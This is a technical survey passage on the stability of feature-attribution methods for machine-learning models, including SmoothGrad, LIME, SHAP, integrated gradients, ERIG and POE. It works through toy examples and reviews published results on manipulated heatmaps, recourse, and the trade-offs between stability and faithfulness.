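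Their mathematical argument starts from the Hessian H, the table of the model's second derivatives. When the input changes by a small amount δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ. A linear model has a Hessian of zero, so its gradient never moves. The simplest model whose gradient can move is a single unit, S = g(w·x), where w is a list of weights and g is a curved function. If every input shifts by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, each score changes by the fraction

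ε · (|w₁| + … + |w_d|) · g″/g′

and the sum in brackets grows with the number of inputs d. For weights of total length 1 spread evenly over the inputs, the sum is √d. That is about 55 for the small photographs in CIFAR-10 and about 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. Ghorbani and colleagues did find CIFAR-10 images harder to attack than ImageNet ones, which fits.

The single unit cannot produce the observed effect. Its scores all change by the same fraction, and each heatmap is rescaled so that its scores sum to 1, so this model's heatmap would not change. For some pixels to gain importance at the expense of others, the network needs several units with different weights, and a small change in the input has to alter which of them are active.

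### The surface of constant output

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and gave images explanations of their own choosing. They changed a photograph of a dog until its heatmap matched that of a cat, and in another case until the heatmap spelled out a text saying that someone had manipulated the explanation. Their search minimised

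‖h(x′) − h_target‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where x is the original image, x′ the altered one, h the explanation and g the network's full list of class outputs. The first term pulls the explanation towards the target, and the second keeps all the outputs where they were. The number γ sets the balance. They ran this on 100 ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods, with a network called VGG-16. Every image kept its class, and the outputs typically moved by about 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

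All the inputs that give a model the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient of the output is always at right angles to it. An attacker who changes the input while keeping the output constant moves along this surface. The gradient can change direction a lot over a short distance only if the surface bends sharply there.

The two-input model from the last section, f = max(x₁, x₂), bends abruptly where x₁ = x₂. Its output is 1.00 along two lines that meet at the corner (1, 1): x₁ = 1 below the corner and x₂ = 1 to its left. The input (1.00, 0.99) is on the first line and (0.99, 1.00) is on the second, each 0.01 from the corner. Moving between them along these lines keeps the output at 1.00 but turns the gradient 90 degrees, from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

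Networks built from ReLU units have a great many such corners, because each unit switches abruptly at zero. Dombrowski and colleagues replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth function that follows it closely:

softplus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

A large β gives almost exactly ReLU, and a small β gives a gentle curve. For a network with softplus units they prove that

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, p₀) ≤ β · C · d(p, p₀)

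Here p and p₀ are two inputs on the same surface, n is the gradient rescaled to length 1, and λ_max is the strongest curvature nearby. C depends on the network's weights. The distance d is the length of the shortest route along the surface, which can be much longer than the straight line between the two inputs. Two nearly identical images may therefore be far apart by this measure and have very different explanations. The limit is proportional to β, so a smaller β guarantees a steadier explanation.

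In the two-input model, max(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ plus a ReLU applied to x₁ − x₂. Replacing the ReLU by a softplus with β = 11 smooths the corner at x₁ = x₂, so the gradient is (0.53, 0.47) at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.47, 0.53) at (1.00, 1.01).

Dombrowski and colleagues use the softplus network only to compute the explanation and keep the ReLU network for the prediction. Lowering β on their manipulated images restored the original heatmaps for all six methods. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed explanation directly, but with much less success. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of about 1 works well in practice, but the right value depends on the size of the numbers inside the network. In the two-input model, β = 1 would give (0.5025, 0.4975), which hardly distinguishes the two inputs.

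### Why LIME and SHAP vary on the same input

LIME fits its formula to randomly altered copies of the input, so each new set of copies gives a slightly different formula. In SHAP, a feature's effect depends on which other features the method has already added. Practical versions can try only a sample of the possible combinations, so their results vary too. Many also use a random sample of background examples to stand in for missing features.

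In the two-input model, sampling orders at random can change which feature ranks higher. With (0, 0) as the starting point and (1.00, 0.99) as the input to explain, x₁ gets the full 1.00 and x₂ gets nothing if x₁ comes first. If x₂ comes first, it gets 0.99 and x₁ gets the remaining 0.01. The average over both orders is 0.505 for x₁ and 0.495 for x₂. Sampling is unnecessary with only two orders, but an estimate from ten random orders would rank x₂ higher 38% of the time. With 1,000 orders, the ranking would still be wrong 36% of the time because the two scores are so close.

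Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, offer a way to find out how far down a ranking such near-ties begin. They run the method 50 times on the same input and estimate the distribution of each feature's scores. They then rank the features by average score and measure how far apart the distributions of two features are:

distance = 1 − (area under both curves) / (area under either curve)

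The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. A ranking is k-stable if k is the largest number for which every pair among the top k features is at least 0.9 apart.

If two features' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a distance of 0.9 means that their averages are about 2.7 standard deviations apart. If the two scores also vary independently, a single run would put them in the wrong order about 3% of the time. SHAP scores often do not vary independently, because they have to add up to a fixed total. In the extreme case, where one score rises by exactly as much as the other falls, the error rate is 9%. The distance does not reflect this dependence because it is calculated from each feature's scores separately.

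The definition also compares features only within the top k. A value of 3 means that the first three features are in a reliable order, but the third may not be reliably ahead of the fourth. A value of 1 involves no comparison, so it doesn't show that the first feature belongs in first place.

Conti and colleagues tested 50 inputs from each of four tabular datasets, on diabetes, heart disease, mobile phone prices and customer churn. For random forests, SHAP's k was at least as high as LIME's on every input for churn and diabetes, on 96% of inputs for phones and on 74% for heart disease. On churn and diabetes, SHAP's scores hardly changed over the 50 runs. They also tested DiCE, which derives its scores from counterfactual explanations. On the phone data, random numbers had a k at least as high as DiCE's for 82% of inputs.

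A group of top features can be reliable even when their order is not. In a variant of the test, Conti and colleagues check whether each of the top k features is clearly separated from each feature outside the group. For LIME on the churn data, the top six features passed for about 60% of inputs, and the top four for only about 30%. For those explanations, reporting six features without ranking them would therefore be better than reporting four.

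All these results depend on how many samples the method draws in each run, because more samples narrow the distributions. They also depend on the chosen threshold of 0.9, and a lower one gives higher values of k. The test measures only repeatability, so a method that returned the same wrong scores every time would get a perfect result.

### Baselines, bins and widths

Integrated gradients is deterministic once a baseline is chosen. In the two-input model with baseline (0, 0), the first input is larger all along the straight path to (1.00, 0.99), so the scores are (1.00, 0). For (1.00, 1.01), they are (0, 1.01). The ratio of the change in explanation to the change in input is 71, the same as for the plain gradient, because each path stays on one side of the line x₁ = x₂ and averaging the gradient along it has no smoothing effect.

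Changing only the baseline, to (0, 0.5), gives attributions of (0.02, 0.48) for the first input and (0, 0.51) for the second, and the ratio drops to 1.8. But nearly all the credit goes to x₂ in both cases, even the one where x₁ is larger than x₂. A tester who reported only the ratio would not know that the explanations were more stable because of the choice of baseline.

LIME has a setting of this kind in its usual form for tables, where it first sorts each feature's values into bins. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that two inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, while two almost identical inputs on either side of a boundary may get completely different ones. In the earlier loan example, a bin boundary at £40,050 would separate the applicants earning £40,000 and £40,100, however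 smooth the bank's model was.

### What averaging over noisy copies guarantees

Sushant Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that SmoothGrad's average over noisy copies is stable, and that a simplified LIME gives the same explanation. Their version, C-LIME, skips the binning, draws the altered copies from a normal distribution around the input, and fits a linear formula that weights every copy equally. Its slopes are the covariances between the features and the model's output, divided by the variance of the noise. By Stein's lemma, they equal the average gradient over the same noise. So with enough samples, C-LIME and SmoothGrad return the same scores, although C-LIME only runs the model and SmoothGrad reads its gradients.

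In the two-input model, we can average the gradient over many copies of the input, with independent normal noise (standard deviation 0.1) added to each value. At (1.00, 0.99), x₁ is the larger input in 53% of the noisy copies, so the average gradient is (0.53, 0.47). At (1.00, 1.01), it is (0.47, 0.53). The explanation changes by 0.08 between the two points, compared with 1.41 without noise, and the ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input falls from 71 to about 4.

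The theorem sets a limit on this ratio for any two inputs, however close. Agarwal and colleagues print it as G/(2σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and G is the greatest length that the model's gradient can have. In the two-input model G is 1, so with σ = 0.1 the limit should be 5. But a tiny step from (1, 1) in the direction that raises x₁ and lowers x₂ gives a ratio of 5.6, so the printed constant is too small. The error is in a lemma in the appendix. The proof replaces an integral with the total variation distance, a measure of how different two distributions are, but that distance is only half the integral. With the missing factor of 2, the limit becomes G/σ, or 10 here, and the theorem holds. The following table shows what different amounts of noise do:

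| Standard deviation of the noise | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Ratio for the step to (1.00, 1.01) | Largest ratio anywhere | Printed limit | Corrected limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | (1, 0) | 71 | Unlimited | None | None |
| 0.01 | (0.76, 0.24) | 37 | 56 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | 4.0 | 5.6 | 5 | 10 |
| 1 | (0.503, 0.497) | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 1 |

Adding more noise always improves the stability score, but when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the importance scores of the inputs are nearly equal and barely indicate which input matters.

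The smoothed scores also measure something different from the plain gradient. They are the exact gradient of a blurred version of the model, whose output at (1.00, 0.99) is 1.05 instead of 1.00. The original model's output at this input does not respond to x₂ until x₂ passes 1.00, and its gradient is not (0.53, 0.47) at any input. The smoothed scores can still be more useful to someone interested in the surrounding region. If x₂ rises to 1.01, the smoothed slope predicts an output of 1.009, close to the true 1.01, whereas the plain gradient predicts 1.00. If x₂ falls to 0.98 instead, the plain gradient is exactly right and the smoothed slope predicts a drop that does not happen. The smoothed scores also distinguish inputs where x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal from inputs where one is clearly larger. At (1.50, 0.50) they are (1.00, 0.00), whereas the plain gradient is (1, 0) both there and at (1.00,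 0.99).

The guarantee covers the exact average, which needs infinitely many samples. With 50 noisy copies, the first score in the example has a standard error of 0.07, larger than the 0.056 difference between the two inputs. If each input is explained with fresh noise, the measured difference will mostly reflect that noise. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the number of samples SmoothGrad needs grows with the square of the desired precision, so halving the error takes four times as many. Their corresponding bound on the number of samples for C-LIME is much higher and grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

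Far fewer samples were enough in their experiments. They trained small neural networks on a simulated dataset with two features, on the finances of 10,503 Polish companies and on 12,330 online shopping sessions. SmoothGrad and C-LIME agreed closely after about 100 samples. To test stability, they gave each input ten neighbours. The largest difference between explanations approached zero as the number of samples grew, and SmoothGrad reached that point sooner, at about 200 samples. The test was easy, though, because the noise for the explanations had a standard deviation of 1, while the neighbours differed from the original by noise of only 0.1. On the two real datasets, where the researchers had scaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1, each explanation therefore averaged over a large part of the data.

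### Smoother models

Another way to get stable explanations is to make the model itself smoother, and Ghorbani and colleagues had already suggested training networks with limits on their non-linearity. Khan and colleagues connect model smoothness to explanation stability through explainer astuteness, the probability that two inputs drawn from the data, at most r apart, get explanations that differ by at most λ times the distance between the inputs. A value of 1 means that every such pair meets this bound. Astuteness measures how often an explanation method meets the bound across a dataset, whereas the local Lipschitz estimate measures the worst case around one input.

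Suppose that, for at least a share 1 − α of close pairs of inputs, the model's outputs differ by at most L times the distance between the inputs. Each SHAP score is a weighted average of differences between two outputs, one with the feature and one without it. If each output changes by at most L times the distance, a difference between two outputs changes by at most twice that, and so does the average. Combining the d scores with Euclidean distance multiplies this bound by √d. SHAP therefore has an astuteness of at least 1 − β for λ = 2√d·L, meaning that for at least a share 1 − β of close pairs, the explanations differ by at most λ times the distance between the inputs. Here β is α or somewhat larger, because SHAP also runs the model on inputs with some features set to zero, where the model may be less smooth.

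In the two-input model L is 1, so the limit on the ratio is 2√2, or about 2.8. The exact SHAP scores are (0.505, 0.495) at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.50, 0.51) at (1.00, 1.01), so the ratio is only 0.8. SHAP depends on the model's outputs, which never jump here, although the gradient does. The theorem does not extend to plain gradients because they can jump in this way. It also covers only exact SHAP scores. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had to use an approximation, so sampling noise may explain part of the instability they measured for SHAP.

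Khan and colleagues trained versions of a four-layer network with a strong limit, a weak limit and no limit on L. With stronger limits, the explanations reached an astuteness of 1 at smaller values of λ, as the theory predicts. The guarantee is often loose. For MNIST images with 784 pixels, λ is 56 times L, and the measured astuteness was always above the guaranteed minimum, sometimes by a wide margin. The guarantee is also a poor guide for choosing an explanation method. RISE, which averages the model's output over randomly masked inputs, has a λ half as large as SHAP's but was consistently less astute.

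Their results for LIME and SHAP also differ from those of Conti and colleagues. LIME had higher astuteness than SHAP on all four datasets with a neural network, but SHAP scored higher on three of the four with logistic regression. The two sets of results do not contradict each other, because astuteness compares explanations across neighbouring inputs, while k-stability compares them across repeated runs on one input.

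### Entropy-regularised integrated gradients

Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, try to make integrated gradients stable without averaging over noisy copies. Their method, ERIG, follows the usual path from a baseline to the input. At each step the model's output changes by some amount, and ERIG divides that amount among the features according to the weights

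w_i = exp(g_i²/τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j²/τ)

where g_i is the gradient for feature i at that step. Ordinary integrated gradients corresponds roughly to weights proportional to g_i, and an earlier method called IDGI uses weights proportional to g_i². The temperature τ controls how evenly ERIG spreads the credit. With a very high τ, every pixel gets the same score, and with a very low one, the pixel with the largest gradient takes everything. The formula gives the most even weights that still put a required amount of weight on sensitive features.

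Their theorem splits the change in an explanation into two parts. One comes from changes in the model's output along the path, which an accurate explanation ought to reflect. The other comes from changes in the weights, and its upper limit is proportional to 1/τ. The theorem does not determine the best τ, so they tried values from 0.001 to 1,000 and chose 3.

They tested eleven networks, six on ImageNet and five on photographs of cats and dogs, and compared ERIG with five other methods. For each of 100 images they drew 50 random neighbours within 0.1 per pixel. On average, they report, ERIG was about 47 times as stable as the next-best method. It also matched the strongest methods on tests of faithfulness that use the ranking of the pixels. These are the ImageNet results for two of their three stability measures, where lower is better:

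| Network | Max-sensitivity, next best | Max-sensitivity, ERIG | RIS, next best | RIS, ERIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 0.0100 | 0.000086 | 12.5 | 1.07 |
| EfficientNet | 0.0040 | 0.000067 | 6.3 | 1.27 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.0051 | 0.00010 | 9.9 | 2.20 |
| ViT-Base | 0.0093 | 0.00030 | 7.1 | 4.95 |
| EVA-02 | 0.0053 | 0.000067 | 11.7 | 1.60 |
| DeiT3 | 0.0078 | 0.000039 | 9.6 | 0.76 |

ERIG improves max-sensitivity by about 30 to 200 times, but relative input stability (RIS) by only 1.4 to 13 times. Much of the difference probably comes from the size of the scores. Yeh and colleagues rescaled every explanation to length 1 before computing max-sensitivity, but Myana and colleagues' formula doesn't include this step. ERIG spreads the change in output over roughly 150,000 numbers, so its scores and any changes in them are tiny. Myana and colleagues' version of RIS is a fairer comparison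 because it divides by the length of the whole explanation. ERIG still has the better RIS on ten of the eleven networks. The exception is a vision transformer on the pet photographs, where ERIG's RIS of 26.0 was the worst of the six methods.

The baseline still matters. Replacing the black baseline image with a random colour for each photograph raised ERIG's max-sensitivity on ResNet101 from 0.000086 to 0.011, more than a hundredfold. The same change made almost no difference on EVA-02.

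The theorem assumes that the gradient changes gradually, which is false for networks with ReLU units. Myana and colleagues respond that the theorem holds for a slightly blurred copy of the network, and that the copy can be arbitrarily close to the original. But with less blur, the copy's gradient can change faster, and the theorem's limit on how much the explanation can change grows without bound. In the two-input model, starting from (0, 0) with τ = 3, ERIG gives (0.58, 0.42) at (1.00, 0.99) and (0.42, 0.59) at (1.00, 1.01), for a ratio of 12 instead of 71. The explanation still jumps at the line x₁ = x₂, though by less, so pairs of inputs closer to the line on either side would still give arbitrarily high ratios. ERIG also gives x₂ a score of 0.42 at the first input, although changing x₂ slightly would not have affected the output anywhere along the path after the starting point.

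## What a stability score cannot show

In the two-input model, adding noise to SmoothGrad makes its scores more stable and less informative. Taken to the extreme, this gives a method that ignores the input. Suppose the bank's software gave every applicant the same explanation: income −0.05, debt −0.25 and years in the job +0.05. The explanations' local Lipschitz estimate and max-sensitivity would both be 0, the best possible value, whatever the model did.

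Subhash and colleagues warn that minimising sensitivity alone leads to a constant explanation. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations*, note that the Lipschitz estimate gives a perfect result to a method that always gives the same explanation, however wrong that explanation is. But a constant explanation can also be correct. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so its gradient explanation should never change. A score of 0 therefore cannot distinguish a perfect explanation of a linear model from a worthless explanation of a neural network.

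Sengupta and colleagues included other controls for this in their benchmark besides the constant explanation. One of them, MeanAttrib, apparently gives every input the average attribution. It had a perfect ERI-T of 1, and its top-ranked features predicted the target with an R² of 0.23. Sengupta and colleagues recommend pairing the index with a check that the explanations are useful. Predicting the target is an imperfect check because the model may not use a feature that predicts the target well.

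### Close inputs, different reasons

A more serious objection is that a faithful explanation sometimes has to change even when the input barely does. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) illustrates this with a decision tree, a model that applies a series of yes/no tests to the input. The first test is whether the second feature is below 3, so two inputs that differ only in that feature, at 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches, which may use entirely different features.

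To put numbers on this, suppose that below 3 the tree outputs 1 if x₁ is above 5 and 0 otherwise, and that from 3 upwards it applies the same rule to x₃. The inputs (8, 2.99, 8) and (8, 3.01, 8) both get an output of 1, for different reasons. Three ways of explaining them give these results:

| Explanation | At (8, 2.99, 8) | At (8, 3.01, 8) | Change in explanation / change in input |
|---|---|---|---|
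| Plain gradient | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| SHAP, with (0, 0, 0) as the starting point | (1, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 35 |
| The feature tested after the first split | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 71 |

The tree's output is flat between its splits, so the gradient there is zero, which is perfectly stable but uninformative. SHAP also runs the tree with x₂ set to 0, so at the second input it gives half the credit to x₁, which the tree does not use there. The third explanation describes the tree's last step exactly but is the least stable.

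Zhou and colleagues still see some value in stability, because explanations that vary slowly are easier to understand, whether or not they are correct. Their paper measures how well people can understand a set of explanations by writing down a general rule and counting how often it holds. For a network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, SHAP gave the word "memorable" a score of 0.48 in one sentence. Only 3.1% of more strongly positive words scored at least as high, though a reader might expect them to. To be right about 90% of the time, the rule for these words had to allow any score from −0.01 to 1. This shows that the explanations are hard to predict, but not whether SHAP or the network is responsible.

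Laugel and colleagues make a similar argument about counterfactual explanations, which in their work are nearby inputs that the model puts in another class. They draw three neighbouring inputs, a, b and c. Inputs a and b are close to different parts of the boundary between classes, so their counterfactuals lie in different directions. Inputs a and c get different counterfactuals because the classifier behaves erratically there. In both cases the high Lipschitz ratio comes only from the local shape of the boundary, and the explanation method has not failed. The drawing is schematic, so it does not show how common such cases are.

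Comparing two methods on the same model does not always solve the problem, even though the model's contribution is the same for both. In the tree above, the method with the lower ratio left out more of the change in reasoning. Laugel and colleagues also cite their earlier work, which found some methods too stable to be accurate locally.

### Where the output jumps

Sengupta and colleagues turn a version of this objection into a theorem. They call an explanation E locally faithful to a model f at an input x if there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every x′ in some neighbourhood of x,

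d(E(x), E(x′)) ≥ c · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

where d is the distance between explanations. In words, if the output changes, the explanation has to change by at least a proportionate amount. The condition is there to exclude constant explanations.

The theorem concerns a model whose output jumps at x, meaning that some inputs arbitrarily close to x have outputs that differ from f(x) by at least a fixed amount η. By the condition above, their explanations differ from E(x) by at least c·η. Stability at x would require this difference to shrink to zero as the inputs approach x, so no locally faithful explanation is stable at a jump. For the applicant whose probability rises from 0.35 to 0.70 at an income cut-off, with c = 1, the explanations on the two sides must differ by at least 0.35, even if the incomes differ by a penny.

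The proof is correct, but the condition is a poor definition of faithfulness. It rules out the gradient of a linear model, because the output changes from input to input and the gradient does not. Sengupta and colleagues use that same explanation elsewhere in their paper as an example of perfect stability. Yet a method that attributed the model's entire output to income, whatever the model used, would satisfy the condition with c = 1.

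The conclusion holds for SHAP, however, without any assumption about faithfulness. Exact SHAP scores add up to the prediction minus a fixed baseline, so their sum must jump by 0.35 if the prediction does. With three features, the smallest possible change in the scores spreads the jump evenly and has a Euclidean length of 0.35/√3, or about 0.20. SHAP is therefore unstable at every jump in a decision tree or random forest.

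Sengupta and colleagues do not claim that stable explanations are impossible in general, and they suggest smoothing the model or measuring stability away from its jumps. Many testers already avoid the jumps by discarding neighbours with a different prediction. The probabilities from an ordinary neural network do not jump, though they can change very quickly. The theorem also doesn't apply to the two inputs in the tree example, because the output is 1 on both sides of the split.

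### Explanations that tell people what to change

A refused applicant may care less about how the model works than about what would change its decision, which researchers call recourse. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022), Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven prove that providing recourse can conflict with stability.

"Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust" treats an attribution as a direction in which to move an input. Each person can change their input by at most a distance δ and wants the change to achieve some goal, such as raising the model's output by at least τ. An attribution method is recourse sensitive if, whenever the goal is within a person's reach, the scores point towards an input within δ that achieves it. Any direction that works will do, whatever the length of the vector, and if no change within δ works,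 the scores can be anything. The paper proves that, for any δ above zero and any goal that depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change, apart from trivial cases, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous. Continuity only requires that the explanation doesn't jump as the input changes, which is about the weakest form of stability.

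The definition is permissive, which makes the theorem stronger, and even very simple models can cause the problem. Suppose the model is f(x) = x², with a single feature, and people want to raise the output by 0.5 and can move x by at most 1. Anyone with x below −0.25 can succeed only by moving left, so the score there must be negative. Anyone with x above 0.25 must move right, so the score must be positive. Between these values, either direction works. A score that changes continuously from negative to positive must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction to someone who could have reached the goal.

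SmoothGrad gives a score of 2x for this model, however much noise it uses, so it fails to provide recourse at x = 0. The score is stable by ordinary standards, since it never changes by more than twice the change in the input, and it equals the exact gradient. The theorem therefore concerns a conflict between stability and usefulness for one purpose, recourse, and a method can be faithful to the gradient without serving that purpose.

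Fokkema and colleagues also show the failure on photographs. They imagine a website that accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out from the background. The website measures this by the squared difference in average brightness between the two, which is x² again, with x as the difference. In one rejected picture, the gradient methods gave every pixel a score of 0, which for this formula means that the person and the background were equally bright on average. Making the background either lighter or darker would have helped. SHAP gave all the pixels a barely visible negative score, and LIME, with the person and the background as its two patches, gave them all a large positive one. Changing every pixel by the same amount doesn't change the contrast, so none of the explanations helped the user get the picture accepted.

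Counterfactual explanations, by contrast, always provide recourse but can change abruptly between nearby inputs. Suppose a model rejects every point inside a circle of radius 1 centered at the origin and accepts the rest. The nearest accepted point to (0.01, 0) is (1, 0), and the nearest to (−0.01, 0) is (−1, 0). Two people at these rejected points are 0.02 apart, but one has to move 0.99 to the right and the other 0.99 to the left. Their explanations therefore differ by 1.98, which is 99 times the distance between them.

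Fokkema and colleagues argue that the problem affects everyone near the centre of the circle, not only the few people exactly at it, because they all have close neighbours who get very different advice. They also find models for which both properties are possible. If the accepted inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted points stays inside it, each rejected person has exactly one nearest accepted point, and that point moves continuously as the person's input changes. A linear classifier's accepted region is convex, but adding a single squared feature can make it non-convex.

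Where the two properties conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first. They also suggest giving people several options instead of one. In the x² example, everyone between −0.25 and 0.25 would be told that both directions work, so the advice would not have to flip at an arbitrary point.

### Trading faithfulness for stability

Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, make the compromise between faithfulness and stability explicit. Their method, POE, skips the usual formulas for producing scores and directly searches for the explanations e₁, e₂, … of inputs x₁, x₂, … that minimise

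λ_F · Σₙ ‖eₙ − ∇f(xₙ)‖² + λ_R · Σₙ,ₘ sₙₘ ‖eₙ − eₘ‖²

The first sum measures unfaithfulness as each explanation's distance from the model's gradient. The second measures instability as the differences between explanations, weighted by sₙₘ, which can be larger for more similar inputs. The user sets λ_F and λ_R. Both sums can be zero only if the gradient is the same at all the inputs, as it is in a linear model.

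For the two inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (1.00, 1.01) in the two-input model, with all weights s equal to 1, the best explanations are:

| λ_F | λ_R | Explanation of (1.00, 0.99) | Explanation of (1.00, 1.01) | Unfaithfulness | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.64 | 0.16 |
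| Near 0 | Near 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 |

The first step reduces instability by three quarters, with a quarter of the greatest possible loss in faithfulness. Further reductions in instability lose proportionally more faithfulness.

How much faithfulness a stable explanation loses also depends on how we define faithfulness. Tadesse and colleagues offer a second definition, under which an explanation is faithful if multiplying each feature by its score and adding the results gives the model's output. The scores (0.505, 0.5) do this exactly for both inputs, giving 1.00 and 1.01. A constant explanation is therefore perfectly faithful here under this definition, but stability and faithfulness would conflict again with more inputs on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂.

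In their experiments, Tadesse and colleagues compared POE with SmoothGrad, LIME and two methods that search for good combinations of properties. They used formulas with three features, such as sums of cubes, sines and exponentials. For most formulas, only POE produced the whole range of best compromises. That is unsurprising, since POE minimises the same quantities that they used for scoring. The more interesting finding is that adding noise to SmoothGrad often failed to trade one property for the other. We can see why by working out the average gradient for a single feature, with normal noise of standard deviation σ:

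| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Effect when σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x³ | 3x² | 3x² + 3σ² | Every score is 3 too high, and the differences between inputs stay the same |
| eˣ | eˣ | e^(σ²/2) · eˣ | The scores and the differences between them are both 65% too large |
| sin x | cos x | e^(−σ²/2) · cos x | The scores and the differences between them both shrink by 39% |

The sine is the only function for which smoothing has the expected effect of increasing stability while reducing faithfulness. For the cube, smoothing reduces faithfulness without improving stability, and for the exponential it makes both worse. Tadesse and colleagues report the same pattern for the cubes and the exponentials.

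Smoothing an explanation can make it both more stable and more faithful to the model. Yeh and colleagues tested this on MNIST digits using two measures. Sensitivity is how much the explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and infidelity is the average squared error in using the explanation's scores to predict how the output responds to changes in the input. As they increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0, sensitivity kept falling, while infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose.

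The two-input model behaves similarly. At (1.00, 0.99), with random changes of standard deviation 0.1, the plain gradient has an infidelity of 0.0089. Smoothing with noise of the same size halves it to 0.0045, because many of the changes cross the line x₁ = x₂ and the smoothed scores reflect this. But with noise of standard deviation 1, the scores at (1.50, 0.50) become (0.76, 0.24). Changes of about 0.1 practically never make x₂ matter there, so the plain gradient was already right and smoothing introduces an error. A smoothed explanation can describe the neighbourhood better than the gradient does, as long as the smoothing covers about the same area as the changes people care about.

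Whether smoothing improves an explanation can depend on the metric. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) presents MeTFA, which smooths explanations by approximating the median of many heatmaps. The original versions of RISE and Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, scored higher overall than their smoothed versions on standard faithfulness metrics, but lower on new "robust" metrics proposed in the same paper. The paper's suggested reason is that unsmoothed heatmaps pick up features that do not survive small amounts of noise. But if the model uses those features, a faithful heatmap should include them.

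Explanations can also be stable without losing faithfulness if the model itself is robust. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model. Yeh and colleagues found supporting evidence in a network that had been through adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to mislead the network. All the explanation methods they tried had both lower sensitivity and lower infidelity on this network than on an ordinary one. For a model that is not robust, Tan and Tian combine it with a kernel, a function that blends nearby values, and prove that the resulting explanations are strictly more robust. But these explanations describe the blended model, so they may be less faithful to the original.

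For gradient explanations, a steady output is not enough. As the two-input model shows, the slope has to be steady too.

### Stability as evidence of faithfulness

Some researchers think robustness is a reason to believe an explanation. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretations that meet robustness requirements should help uncover the model's real reasoning. Their position paper has no experiments of its own and bases this claim on a 2021 study by Yin and co-authors, which found robustness to be an effective criterion for faithfulness.

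Their main example is a translation model that turns "the doctor" into a masculine phrase in Spanish. Suppose that all the doctors in the training data are men, and all the men are doctors. A researcher finds a neuron that leads the model to choose the masculine form, and wants to know whether it responds to doctors or to men. Both readings fit every example in the training data. If the neuron also fires for men who are not doctors, the "doctor" reading fails on new sentences, and the model is less likely to be assuming gender from profession.

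The argument works because the reading is a claim about when the neuron fires, which new sentences can show to be false. A stable list of feature scores contains no such claim. Lee and colleagues also use "robustness" in a broader sense than the tests in this literature usually measure, since they want interpretations to hold far outside the training data. They call reproducibility necessary but not sufficient, and they would choose between the two readings by testing their differing predictions on new data.

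An unstable result can show that an explanation is wrong, but a stable result doesn't support the conclusion that it is right. If LIME gives two different lists of scores for the same applicant and the same model, at least one list must be inaccurate, because both answer the same question. If the gradient of a linear model seems to vary between inputs, the software has a bug.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's case for explanations that are more stable than the model depends on a different aim, understanding the phenomenon behind the data. A doctor who uses the tree to learn about a disease has little interest in a sudden change at exactly 3, which may have come from a few patients in the training data. Tadesse and colleagues cite user studies in which people reasoning about what would happen in other cases did better with robust explanations, while people auditing a model did better with faithful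 ones. Even for the doctor, though, stability can only help rule explanations out. The husky classifier relies on snow in many pictures, so a heatmap of the snow could be very stable and still teach a biologist nothing about huskies.

### How much relative scores help

The relative scores described earlier divide the change in explanation by the change in the model's output or hidden layers, which partly meets the main objection. At the income cut-off, the Lipschitz estimate for SHAP has no upper limit, because the two incomes can be arbitrarily close. If the SHAP scores change by the minimum of 0.20, dividing by the 0.35 change in predicted probability gives about 0.6 however close the incomes are, so SHAP is no longer penalised for reporting the jump.

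Dividing by the change in output makes the tree example worse, however. Both inputs get an output of 1, so the score depends on the small constant in the denominator. If that constant is 0.001, SHAP's change of 0.71 becomes a score of about 710. Dividing this way can account for a change in explanation only when the output also changes, and here only the model's reasoning changed.

Hidden layers can help in this case, because a network trained to imitate the tree would need units that switch when x₂ passes 3. But a network can also contain units that vary strongly and have little effect on the prediction. These enlarge the denominator too, which could make a noisy explanation method look stable. The tester has to choose a layer and assume that changes in it matter to the output.

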